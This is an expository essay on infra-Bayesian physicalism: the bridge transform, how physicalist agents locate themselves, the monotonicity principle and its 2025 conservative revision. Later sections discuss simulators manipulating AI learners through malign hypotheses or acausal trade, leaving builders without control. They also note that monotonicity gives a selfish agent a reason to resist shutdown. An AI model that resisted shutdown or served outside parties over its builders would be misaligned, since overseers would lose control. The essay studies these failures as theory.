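An agent smaller than its world needs these sets because it can't hold a complete and correct description of the world, and the usual Bayesian guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true. In an example that Kosoy discussed with Filan, an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule it could learn, but none of its hypotheses fits the odd days. Hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict all the bits, so one that is wrong about the even days can end up with the most weight because it is less wrong about the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rule for even days and leave the odd days unconstrained. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no greater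 than the worst case it calculated.

### A joint belief about physics and programs

An IBP hypothesis covers both the physical world and the output of every program. The physical state or history of the world, x, comes from a set Φ. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one can describe the world as tennis balls and another as quantum fields. A computational universe, y, is a complete table of program outputs, and Γ is the set of all such tables. In one table 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. Only one table is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which, so it has to consider many. The tables also list outputs for programs that never halt, which is harmless because no observation could contradict those entries.

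The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of ways to distribute weight over pairs (y, x). *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later introduction to the theory that also revises it, calls each of these a contribution. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than one. Θ has to be closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. If it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights.

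The useful information lies in the links between y and x. If a computer is about to print the thousandth digit of pi, the hypothesis pairs tables in which that digit is 7 with screens that show a 7, and so on for the other digits. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such links. Kosoy replied that the prior starts with every kind of link, including none at all, and that evidence narrows them down. This explains how an agent could learn the right link, but not how many bits a hypothesis needs to describe it, which we would need to know for a comparison with bridge rules.

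### The red room

In IBP, the universe runs a program to the extent that the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

In Kosoy's example, an agent is about to enter a room that is either red or green. Its program takes its observations as input and outputs an action, either raising the left hand or raising the right. The program could respond to the two colours in four ways, and the last two columns show what physically happens under each hypothesis about the room.

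| Program's output on red | Program's output on green | Hand raised if the room is red | Hand raised if the room is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | left |
| left | right | left | right |
| right | left | right | left |
| right | right | right | right |

If the room is red, the raised hand depends on the program's output on red and not on its output on green. The red-room hypothesis therefore describes a universe that runs the program on red, and an agent with this program concludes that, if the hypothesis is true, it will see red. The hypothesis only needs the physical world to depend on what the program does with that input, so it doesn't need a rule for translating the camera's voltages into the word "red".

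Suppose the left hand goes up in the red room. The physical world is then compatible with only the first two rows of the table. The set of compatible rows, α, represents the facts about computation that the physical world contains. Both rows in α give the same output on red, so the universe runs the program on that input. But they give different outputs on green, so the physical world doesn't determine what the program would do on that input.

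α can also record part of an answer, such as whether a digit is odd. But a world in which 7 × 9 has no settled answer would have to be a strange one. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out, nobody in it could ever work out the product, enter it into a working calculator or arrange 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

By this criterion, Drescher's rock doesn't run the program, however elaborate the code we use to read it, because its atoms would be in the same positions whatever the program's output was. The criterion is less strict about lookup tables. If someone has computed a program's answers and written them in a book, the universe has run the program on those inputs, because the book would be different if the answers were different. If nothing in a hypothesis depends on the agent's program, the agent doesn't exist in that world and can ignore the hypothesis, because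 its choices would make no difference there.

### The definition

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief about triples (y, α, x), written Br(Θ). A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight to a triple (y, α, x) only if y is in α.
2. Choose any function s that assigns a table in Γ to each table in Γ. In every triple, replace y with s(y) and leave α and x alone. Delete the weight of any triple in which s(y) is not in α, then ignore α. The resulting contribution over pairs must belong to Θ, whichever s we chose.

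The first condition requires the correct table to be compatible with the physical world. Without this condition, the world could contain a false result of a computation, such as 7 × 9 = 42 when the correct table has 63.

The second condition tests each claim that the world doesn't depend on some output. If α contains two tables, then under θ the physical state is compatible with both, so swapping one for the other without changing the state should give something the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis rules out the swapped version, the state did depend on the output and α was too large. Swaps to a table outside α don't test anything, so the procedure deletes their weight.

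If s leaves every table unchanged, the second condition means that θ agrees with the original hypothesis about y and x. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves that ignoring α throughout Br(Θ) gives exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds information about which programs run without changing what the hypothesis implies about outputs or physics.

The choice of functions s is harder to justify. Each one can replace a whole table, changing the outputs of many unrelated programs at once. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum measurement, concedes that this "doesn't feel fully principled". Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by the properties they can prove from it. Nobody has shown that it is the only definition with those properties, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists such a proof as a goal for future research.

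### One program, two outputs

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the world has two possible physical states. The agent is completely uncertain about the output but knows how likely each state is given the output.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

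The smaller values add up to 0.3, which is the overlap between the two distributions. One minus the overlap is 0.7, which is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves that the highest possible probability that the program is unrealised, meaning that the universe doesn't run it, is one minus this distance, or 0.3 in the example.

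The second condition shows why. Suppose the output is 0 and we claim that the universe never runs the program. Then all the weight has α = {0, 1}, with 0.9 on state 1 and 0.1 on state 2. If s turns every output into 1, the swapped contribution gives a weight of 0.9 to output 1 with state 1. The hypothesis allows that pair at most 0.2, so the claim fails. The program can be unrealised for at most 0.2 of the weight on state 1. For state 2 the limit is 0.1, because the hypothesis gives that state at most 0.1 when the output is 0. The remaining 0.7 on state 1 must have α = {0}, which means that the world contains the program's output.

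We can picture this world as a machine that runs the program with probability 0.7 and shows the result, using state 1 for output 0 and state 2 for output 1. Otherwise it ignores the program and picks state 1 with probability 2/3. If the output is 0, state 1 has a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.9, as the table requires. Kosoy and Appel also prove that no machine of this kind can match the table if it uses the program with probability less than 0.7.

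The result agrees with common sense at the extremes. If the two distributions are identical, the universe may not be running the program. If they have no state in common, as when a screen always shows the output, the universe is certainly running the program.

### Why a single distribution isn't enough

The example assumes complete uncertainty about the output. Suppose instead that the agent holds one ordinary probability distribution, which gives each output a probability of one half, and that nothing physical depends on the output. We would expect the transform to allow that the universe isn't running the program. To represent this, we set α = {0, 1} for all the weight, half of it with output 0 and half with output 1. If s turns every output into 0, the swapped contribution gives output 0 a weight of 1, but the hypothesis allows it only 0.5. This contribution therefore fails, as does any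 other that adds up to one and leaves the program even partly unrealised. Contributions that add up to one half or less can still pass. Under the transform, the program therefore counts as running, even though nothing physical depends on its output.

Under complete uncertainty, the hypothesis allows all the weight to be on output 0 or all of it to be on output 1, so the swap succeeds. The transform depends on what the world would be like if the output were different. A fixed probability for the output partly rules out this change, and certainty about the output rules it out completely. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis cannot contain the knowledge that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it. This requirement is less odd given that an agent that knows the answer is itself part of the world.

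The agent must be uncertain in this way about its own choices too. To evaluate an action, it keeps only the contributions in which its program outputs that action, without rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. Suppose raising the left hand has a loss of 0.8, raising the right has a loss of 0.3, and the agent has a single distribution that gives the left hand a probability of 1 percent. It would then calculate a loss of 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, for the left hand and 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.3, for the right. It would choose the left hand, the worse action, mainly because it had given that choice a low probability. If the agent is completely uncertain about its choice, the full weight is available for either action, and the calculated losses are 0.8 and 0.3.

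### What the transform can't rule out

In the two-state example, the probability that the universe is running the program can be as high as 1. To show this, we set α = {0} for all the weight when the output is 0. Swapping the output to 1 then deletes all the weight, and the resulting empty contribution belongs to every hypothesis. An agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. So *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calculates the highest probability that an event has not occurred, because the highest probability that it has occurred is always 1, which is uninformative.

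Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might leave out details. A correct hypothesis about tennis balls might not mention that one of the balls contains a chip running a program. If the agent later adopts a finer description that includes the chip, it should be able to conclude that the program is running without contradicting its earlier belief. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves that a more detailed description never makes the transform's result less informative. A theory that allowed an agent to conclude that a program is not running would lose this property in some cases. The drawback is the monotonicity principle, a controversial constraint under which an agent's loss may not rise when the universe runs more computations.

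Uncertainty about how the world displays an output can also make the transform miss a computation. Suppose that under one hypothesis a screen shows a program's output, and under another it shows the opposite. The universe runs the program under either hypothesis. But if we mix the two equally before applying the transform, the screen shows 0 with probability 1/2 whatever the output is, and the transform may then fail to detect that the program runs. The agent therefore applies the transform to each hypothesis separately and mixes the results afterwards. It has to do so anyway, because the hypotheses describe physics in different terms. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* shows that this is equivalent to labelling each state with the hypothesis it came from.

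### Choosing a policy

A physicalist agent's loss depends on what programs output (y) and which facts about them the universe contains (α), but not directly on x. An agent that cares about its own experience assigns losses to the inputs on which the universe runs its program. One that cares about paperclips assigns losses to computations that simulate a world with paperclips. All physicalist agents can therefore express their goals in the same terms, even if they hold different theories of physics.

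As in updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. To evaluate a policy, it applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, mixes the results according to its prior and keeps only the contributions consistent with the policy. The policy's score is the worst expected loss among the remaining contributions, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest score.

This procedure has much the same effect as updating on what the agent has seen, although it contains no updating step. Suppose the prior gives the green-room hypothesis 90 percent and the red-room hypothesis 10 percent. The policy's action on seeing red makes a difference only under the red-room hypothesis, since under the green-room hypothesis the universe doesn't run the program on red. The agent therefore picks that action as if the room were certainly red.

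"Consistent with the policy" is hard to define. Under the definition Kosoy and Appel call the naive counterfactual, the agent's program must output the policy's action on every history. This makes the agent responsible for every run of its program, including runs that someone starts with invented memories. A robot that remembers 100 tests in which a switch was safe would have to allow for the possibility that the tests never happened and that someone is running its program with a memory of them. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent can't rely on its memory, so it can never learn anything with certainty.

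The fair counterfactual makes the agent responsible only for what it does after a real history. A history is real if it meets two conditions:

- At every earlier point in the history, the universe runs the program on the history up to that point, and the program outputs the action that the history records.
- The history is consistent with the agent's computer working correctly. (IBP assumes that the agent can run programs on a computer and observe the results.)

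Filan asked whether falling asleep or being anaesthetised would break the chain. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because the continuity is logical, not physical. The history continues where it left off when the agent wakes. The chain does break if someone starts the program with a hundred-day history when the universe has never run it on the first fifty days, or if the history shows the agent raising its right hand when the program would have raised the left.

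The definition doesn't restrict where the earlier steps take place. If a robot lives through 99 days on Earth and someone in another galaxy simulates only its hundredth day, the universe has run every earlier step, so the history ending in the simulated day counts as real. The fair counterfactual therefore excludes invented pasts but still allows a false present to follow a real past.

Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative. Their only result in its favour is that a policy's score doesn't depend on what the policy would do after histories it makes impossible. The theorems in the work on quantum mechanics hold under both the naive and the fair counterfactual, so they don't help to decide between the two.

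An agent's source code determines its policy, so Kosoy and Appel also define an intelligence score for programs. They draw policies at random from some fixed distribution and find the proportion that do at least as well as the program's own policy. If that proportion is one in 1,024, the program's score is 10 bits. They expect programs with arbitrarily high scores to exist once the theory covers an unlimited future, but they don't define a perfect physicalist agent corresponding to AIXI.

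### Why copies don't add up

α records whether the physical world contains a certain fact about a computation, not how many times it contains it. A universe that runs the agent's program once on red therefore gives the same α as one that runs it 80 times. This settles how a reasoner should weigh its identical copies, since there is nothing to weigh. It needs neither the equal counting that rewards mass simulation nor the location codes that reward landmarks.

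Kosoy defended this view to Filan with an argument about computer hardware. If two servers in different rooms run the same AI, it seems natural to call them two copies, even if we then move them into the same room. Suppose a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. Is it running one copy or two? If we build the computer with thicker wires, so that each signal involves more matter, have we added more of the AI? We can't find a point in this series where one copy becomes two. Kosoy concludes that the number of copies isn't well defined, and that we can only ask whether the universe runs the program on a given input.

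The argument is good but not conclusive. Many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary, and we can tell a crowd from one person without knowing the smallest number of people that makes a crowd. Someone who thinks two distant servers matter more than one could treat the thick wires as a borderline case. The argument works better against a theory that needs an exact count to calculate probabilities, because any count for the thick wires looks arbitrary.

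Copies with different histories remain distinct. Under some hypotheses, the universe runs the agent both seeing red and seeing green, so both experiences occur. But there is no further fact about how many agents have each history.

### Recovering the Cartesian agent

If a physicalist agent really is separate from its environment, it ought to reach the same conclusions as a Cartesian agent. Kosoy and Appel prove that it does in the ordinary case. They start from a causal environment, in which observations depend only on what the agent has actually done and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. They translate it into a physicalist hypothesis as follows:

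- The only program is the agent's own, so each table y in Γ is a complete policy.
- The physical states in Φ are complete histories of actions and observations.
- The agent is completely uncertain about its policy. Given a policy, the original environment determines the probabilities of the histories.

Corollary 4.3 concerns an agent that cares only about its own history. For such an agent, every policy has the same expected loss under the fair counterfactual after the bridge transform as it had in the Cartesian model. The proof also shows that the universe runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur.

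For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the room is red or green. The agent loses one unit for raising its right hand in the red room or its left hand in the green room. A Cartesian agent that always raises its left hand has an expected loss of 0.5. In the physicalist version, half the weight is on the history "red, left". The policies compatible with that history all raise the left hand on red but differ on green, so the universe runs the program only on red and the loss is 0. The other half is on "green, left", where the loss is 1, so the expected loss is again 0.5.

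The result still holds if the agent has a computer that runs other programs, provided those programs aren't linked to the agent's behaviour. If they are, the two kinds of agent can disagree. Suppose the room is red, and a predictor first simulates the agent in a green room to decide what to put in the red one. A Cartesian agent in the red room never sees green, but a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulation as one of its experiences because the universe has run its program on green. It may therefore incur a loss there. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that an agent with less selfish goals should be able to avoid, but they leave the proof for later work.

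*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* reports a more demanding check, in which a simple agent makes quantum measurements and records the results on a memory tape. The hypothesis gives each measurable quantity its standard probabilities but leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. The transform's results don't exactly match the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each measurement selects a single outcome, and the transform may find several copies of the agent with different records. But the probability that no copy of the agent experiences any history in a given set can be close to 1 if standard quantum theory makes the set very unlikely, and has to be close to 0 if it makes the set very likely. This supports the claim that the transform can find an agent in a world whose basic description looks nothing like a list of observations.

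### Finite sets and missing proofs

Kosoy and Appel prove their results for finite sets of programs, physical states and time steps. In this setting, a small change in a hypothesis produces only a small change in its bridge transform, but this fails for continuous quantities. For example, a needle might point to exactly 0.5 if a program outputs 0 and to a slightly higher value if it outputs 1. As long as there is any gap between the two positions, the universe certainly runs the program. If the gap is zero, the universe may not be running it at all. The bridge transform can therefore jump even when the hypothesis changes smoothly. Kosoy and Appel say that a weaker form of continuity still appears to hold.

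The theory also lacks an explicit simplicity prior. Kosoy suggested to Filan adapting Solomonoff's construction by giving each program access to an oracle whose answers are subject to Knightian uncertainty. Without a definite prior, nobody can work out how many bits a physicalist hypothesis needs. The original work also contains no proof of a limit on how much an agent loses while it learns. Kosoy expects simple results to follow from the fair counterfactual, such as that if an experiment would reveal which hypothesis is true at no loss to the agent, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still describes the missing connection to learning theory as the largest gap in IBP.

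## What physicalist agents gain against manipulation, and what they give up

Infra-Bayesian physicalism does not prevent simulators from targeting a learner. Mu, the hypothetical attacker, can still run a physicalist agent's program on false inputs, so the agent still has to consider that its own inputs may be false. Kosoy and Appel claim only that the odds improve, because the true hypothesis no longer includes a long bridge rule. Malign hypotheses should therefore not be "overwhelmingly likely" compared with it. A consensus predictor, which asks for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree, should then be able to handle them.

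### How the odds change

Under a physicalist hypothesis, the agent has to locate itself in the world the hypothesis describes, so we can delete the 400-bit bridge rule and the 50-bit output channel from the earlier comparison. That leaves 200 bits for the true hypothesis and 450 for the malign one, of which 150 describe the simulators' physics and 300 describe their choice of target. The true hypothesis is now 250 bits shorter than the malign one.

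But the 300 bits for choosing a target may disappear too. A Cartesian program prints one stream of data, so it has to specify whose data the simulators copy. A physicalist hypothesis only has to describe a universe that runs the agent's program on the agent's history. If Mu simulates a trillion different targets, the same 150-bit description covers them all. The malign hypothesis is then 50 bits shorter than the true one, and by Kosoy's estimate a consensus predictor could need about 10^15 questions to overcome that gap.

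Kosoy and Appel describe an effect that might replace the selection penalty. If a universe runs the agent on a huge number of histories, the agent's policy hardly changes what happens there, because nearly every experience occurs whatever the agent does. All policies then have about the same expected loss under that hypothesis, so it has little influence on the agent's choice. This should weaken simulators who copy targets indiscriminately. It is less clear how it affects simulators who pick a moderate number of important targets and make the consequences depend on how each one acts. Nobody has calculated the size of the effect, but with the invented numbers it would have to amount to about 40 bits to reduce the gap to ten bits, where about 1,000 questions are enough.

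A physicalist agent also gives more influence to hypotheses under which the universe is more likely to run the agent's program. This lets the agent learn from theories of its own origin, but it may also help simulators, because they run the program on purpose, while in our universe the program may exist only because of a series of accidents.

No theorem establishes the claim, because IBP still has no regret bounds. A completely general bound for the physical world can't be achieved, because some actions are irreversible and an agent can't learn that a step is fatal by taking it. A later attempt to define learning in IBP therefore focuses on learning what programs output, which is possible with enough computing power if running the programs has no side effects. An agent that learned this would come close to planning with its original prior over physical universes. If that prior favoured a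 malign hypothesis, the agent would plan accordingly, so a theorem showing that it learns what programs output would not by itself protect it.

### Would two observers in one universe agree?

Kosoy hopes to prove a different kind of result, based on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Aumann showed that if two people start with the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each agent's prior describes the world from its own point of view. So even if an AI and its user see the same evidence, the AI can become convinced that it is in a simulation when the user has no reason to think so. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, which would rule out this kind of failure.

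Agreement wouldn't be enough if the shared prior favoured simulators, since the AI and the user could then agree on the wrong answer. They may also have different evidence. The user knows that the universe runs the user's program, while the AI knows only that the universe runs the AI's program and that some of the AI's inputs look like reports from a user. A universe in which Mu simulates the AI and fakes those reports fits everything the AI has observed, but not what the user has observed. An agreement theorem would need a way for the AI to share the user's evidence, and the AI can't simply trust the user's reports.

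Physicalist agents may also disagree about which programs the universe runs. The bridge transform counts a computation as running if the agent's beliefs include its result, so the answer looks subjective. Kosoy and Appel reply that once the agent has learned the result, the result is present in the physical world. A second agent who knows that the first is rational and will learn the result must accept this too. Kosoy and Appel present this as a possibility and list a formal study of it among the problems they don't yet know how to approach.

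### Who pays for the source code

AIXI may not match a physicalist agent after a limited loss, even though its universal prior includes every computable way of predicting. Kosoy and Appel accept that for a selfish agent, meaning one that cares only about its own experiences, physicalism is equivalent to a Cartesian framework with a peculiar prior. But a description of that prior must contain the agent's source code, which the agent uses to find itself. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so for AIXI the description would be infinitely long.

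A computable agent's code is finite but may be very long. Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured relative to the Solomonoff prior, can't exceed its description length. Highly intelligent Cartesian agents therefore have long descriptions and give physicalism little initial weight. For an agent whose shortest description is a million bits, the penalty is about a million bits, compared with 400 for the bridge rule in the worked comparison. Likewise, a physicalist agent needs its source code to express the hypothesis that it is separate from its environment, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to Cartesian dualism.

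A physicalist agent can look for itself without including its own source code in each hypothesis. A program can obtain a copy of its own code by a standard technique called quining, and infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) uses that copy after the hypothesis has described the world. The code therefore adds no length to either the true hypothesis or a malign one. The bridge transform is also defined the same way for every hypothesis, so its definition doesn't affect how they compare.

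But the code does lengthen a hypothesis that treats the agent as special. In the towel example, a Cartesian program could add an exception for black frames in about 30 bits. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a physicalist hypothesis needs about as many extra bits as the agent's source code contains, because it has to specify whose experience triggers the exception. They also consider measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's code, which would put physicalism and dualism on roughly equal terms and might help Cartesian algorithms reason like physicalists. That would probably make the exception short again, because a hypothesis could then refer to the agent in very few bits. Resistance to such exceptions seems to depend on giving the agent its code so it can find itself, while still counting that code toward the length of hypotheses that mention it.

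The links between programs and physics could be a larger source of complexity. In the red-room example, the hypothesis simply includes the assumption that the raised hand depends on the program's output. A hypothesis about a real robot also has to make some physical events depend on that output. If it does this by describing the circuits between the processor and the motors, it contains much of a bridge rule, and Mu could save bits by connecting the output to something simpler. The hypothesis doesn't need to describe the robot if the dependence can be derived from the laws of physics and a general rule about how long computations follow from short ones. Kosoy and Appel say that physicalist hypotheses have no bridge penalty, but we can't check this by counting bits without a definite simplicity prior.

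Some Cartesian agents may become physicalists on their own. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might find a short version of its own code that the computer can run, and use it to define a physicalist hypothesis. In her toy example, AIXI has a computer with a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops. A short program can implement AIXI on this computer, so the description of physicalism is no longer infinitely long. Kosoy thinks an agent would still benefit from starting as a physicalist. If she is right that Cartesian agents can make this discovery, some of the bit counts for them are misleading, because such an agent could end up with a kind of hypothesis its designers didn't expect.

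### Attaching value to computations

If each hypothesis still includes a map from physics to the things an agent values, Mu can attack that map even after the bridge rule for observations is removed. IBP needs no such map because it attaches losses to computations. Kosoy and Appel show how this could work for an agent that wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. The designer supplies the program that updates the cells. Part of a grid's history counts as real if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on, and if the universe runs the update program for each of those steps with matching results. The agent then counts the gliders in that part and assumes the worst about the rest of the grid. If several parts of possible histories are real, the one with the lowest loss determines the result.

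For diamonds, the designer has to choose a theory in which diamond can be defined, such as classical physics or non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Two definitions that pick out the same objects in our universe may disagree in another, and Kosoy and Appel don't think there is a single right choice. They also leave open what to do if the theory involves chance. The definition could still take many bits, but the designer writes it once, in the loss function, and Mu can't offer a hypothesis with a shorter definition.

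In return, the agent has to treat a simulation of a thing as the thing itself. Filan asked about a quantum world that contains a simulation of classical physics and a classical world that contains a simulation of quantum mechanics. Kosoy agreed that the agent couldn't prefer one to the other, because it cares about computations and not about what implements them. A paperclip maximiser of this kind would be as satisfied with a sufficiently detailed simulation of a paperclip as with a steel one.

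This makes it harder to distinguish manipulation from trade. Kosoy describes acausal bargaining, in which agents in separate universes benefit each other by reasoning about what the other would do. For example, one agent lives where bananas grow well but wants apples, the other has the opposite problem, and each grows the fruit the other wants. Mu could similarly run simulations of paperclips in its own universe if the agent acts in Mu's favour in ours. The agent would get something it values, so nobody would have deceived it, but the people who built it to make paperclips on Earth would still have lost control of it.

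### The monotonicity principle

In the discussion of the original work, Kosoy illustrated the monotonicity principle with an agent that cares only about the experience of being in a red room and the experience of being in a green one. The universe can run the agent's program on neither input, on red only, on green only or on both. Since running more computations may not raise the loss, the principle requires that

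L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both),

where L is the loss. Having no experience is therefore the worst case and having both is the best, though the agent may prefer red to green or green to red.

The principle holds because the bridge transform cannot rule out that a program is running. If an agent dislikes being in the red room, the worst case always includes a red room missing from its description of the world, and nothing the agent does can exclude this.

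A designer can write a loss function that violates the principle, but Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will act on a different one. In that function, the loss of each case is the highest original loss among all cases in which the universe runs at least the same computations. The table applies this to some invented losses.

| The universe runs the agent on | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
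|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 4 | 9 |
| Red only | 9 | 9 |
| Green only | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer having no experience (4) to being only in the red room (9). The agent treats both cases as 9, so it has no preference between them.

Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent's loss as the loss of its best-off copy. If one copy lives comfortably with a loss of 2 and another suffers with a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2. If a copy's life ends early, the agent counts the worst possible continuation as though it had happened. They call this definition somewhat arbitrary, but any other must also obey the principle. Death must therefore be the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and creating another copy of it can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome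 is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can never do harm, however miserable the people in it are.

Under the best-off rule, simulators can't coerce a selfish agent by threatening to create and torment extra copies of it, as long as a better-off copy exists elsewhere in the same universe. They can still tempt it with an extra copy that has a wonderful life, provided they create the copy only if the agent obeys. They can also threaten it under a hypothesis in which every copy is in their power. Mu's attack uses such a hypothesis, so the rule gives little protection against it.

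### Four responses

Most people think that some lives are worse than no life and that some worlds are worse than an empty one. When a reader asked Kosoy how the theory could model humans, she said she didn't know. The original work offers four possible responses, listed roughly in order of plausibility.

Kosoy and Appel prefer the response that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. We had no evolutionary need to be physicalists, and it took us centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. We might then need a theory of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, with an extra rule that predicts which of several copies "I" will be. That rule would have a description length, and if the agent had to learn it, simulators would again have something to shorten.

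Alternatively, the formalism may be wrong. One could keep only the results of the bridge transform in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel objected in 2021 that this breaks the rule that a more detailed description never makes the conclusions less informative, and they expected it to harm the agent's ability to learn.

Another response appeals to belief in an afterlife. An agent can't have died before, so unless its prior is dogmatic, it will give some probability to an afterlife. Suppose death without an afterlife has the worst possible loss, 10, and the agent gives a 50 percent chance to an afterlife with a loss of 2. Its expected loss from dying is then 6, so it would rather die than live with a loss of 8. This reproduces the preference, but explains it by a belief that many people who have the preference reject.

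The remaining response is to accept the consequences, which Kosoy and Appel argue might do little harm in practice. An AI that adopted a user's goals in this form would choose badly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It could also err by creating several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. The one exception they mention is an AI that serves several users and gives each a separate world, when one user's world contains atrocities that matter to another user.

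This argument seems too optimistic about manipulation. An agent may rarely face a choice between destruction and something worse by chance, but simulators can choose what the agent expects to happen. If the agent would accept any future to avoid destruction, the simulators can use that to control it.

### Criticism and the 2025 revision

In a review about a year after publication, Kosoy wrote that she had found no new problems with the framework but hadn't made much progress on its open questions. She considered the conflict between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. IBP was still her best guess about naturalized induction, and she had designed an alignment proposal, PreDCA, that depends on IBP.

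Many readers found the work hard to assess. One reader who wanted to understand it described a "giant wall of math", and another asked for an explanation of monotonicity without symbols. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* responds to a public request for a simpler account. It mentions separate posts by the same author that criticise infra-Bayesianism in general and explain how it leads to monotonicity. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares the two theories' performance guarantees in general environments, which it identifies as the main motivation for infra-Bayesianism.

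Other readers think that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic, since unknown events sometimes turn out well. Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis and still gives the hypotheses ordinary probabilities. If it learns a hypothesis that limits its chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, it can plan on that basis. This is a good reply about strokes, but it doesn't help with monotonicity, because under the original bridge transform no hypothesis can limit the chance that an unwanted program is running.

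*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, removes this restriction. It credits Kosoy with the mathematics and develops the idea of keeping only the results in which the universe runs as few computations as possible. The new "conservative" bridge transform works as follows:

1. It applies the original transform.
2. It discards any result that remains permissible when we change it so that the universe contains less information about computations.
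3. It applies the original definition's swaps to the remaining results, replacing one table of program outputs with another and deleting any weight that no longer fits.
4. It adds all mixtures of these results, along with every contribution that has smaller weights.

If nothing physical depends on a program's output and the agent is completely uncertain about that output, the agent can now conclude that the program isn't running. It can therefore prefer that a program not run, and a designer can use the losses in the middle column of the table. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies instead of only the best-off one.

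This change is necessary for IBP to avoid "mindcrime" (harming a simulated person by running the simulation), which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists as one of IBP's benefits. An agent that objects to a computation wherever it happens will also avoid running it in its own reasoning, and will use rough estimates instead. A monotonic agent can't object to the computation. But an agent that avoids detailed simulations may learn too little, so the 2025 work suggests that it may have to ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer.

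The revision also has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel anticipated. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs and one possible physical state. Under the conservative transform, an agent that is completely uncertain about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then narrows its beliefs to a single output, it concludes that the program is running. More information should only have eliminated possibilities, but here it leads the agent to a conclusion it had ruled out. The original transform avoids this because it allows from the start that the program may be running. Kosoy and Appel expected the drawback to make learning harder, but nobody can yet show whether it does, because IBP has no learning theory.
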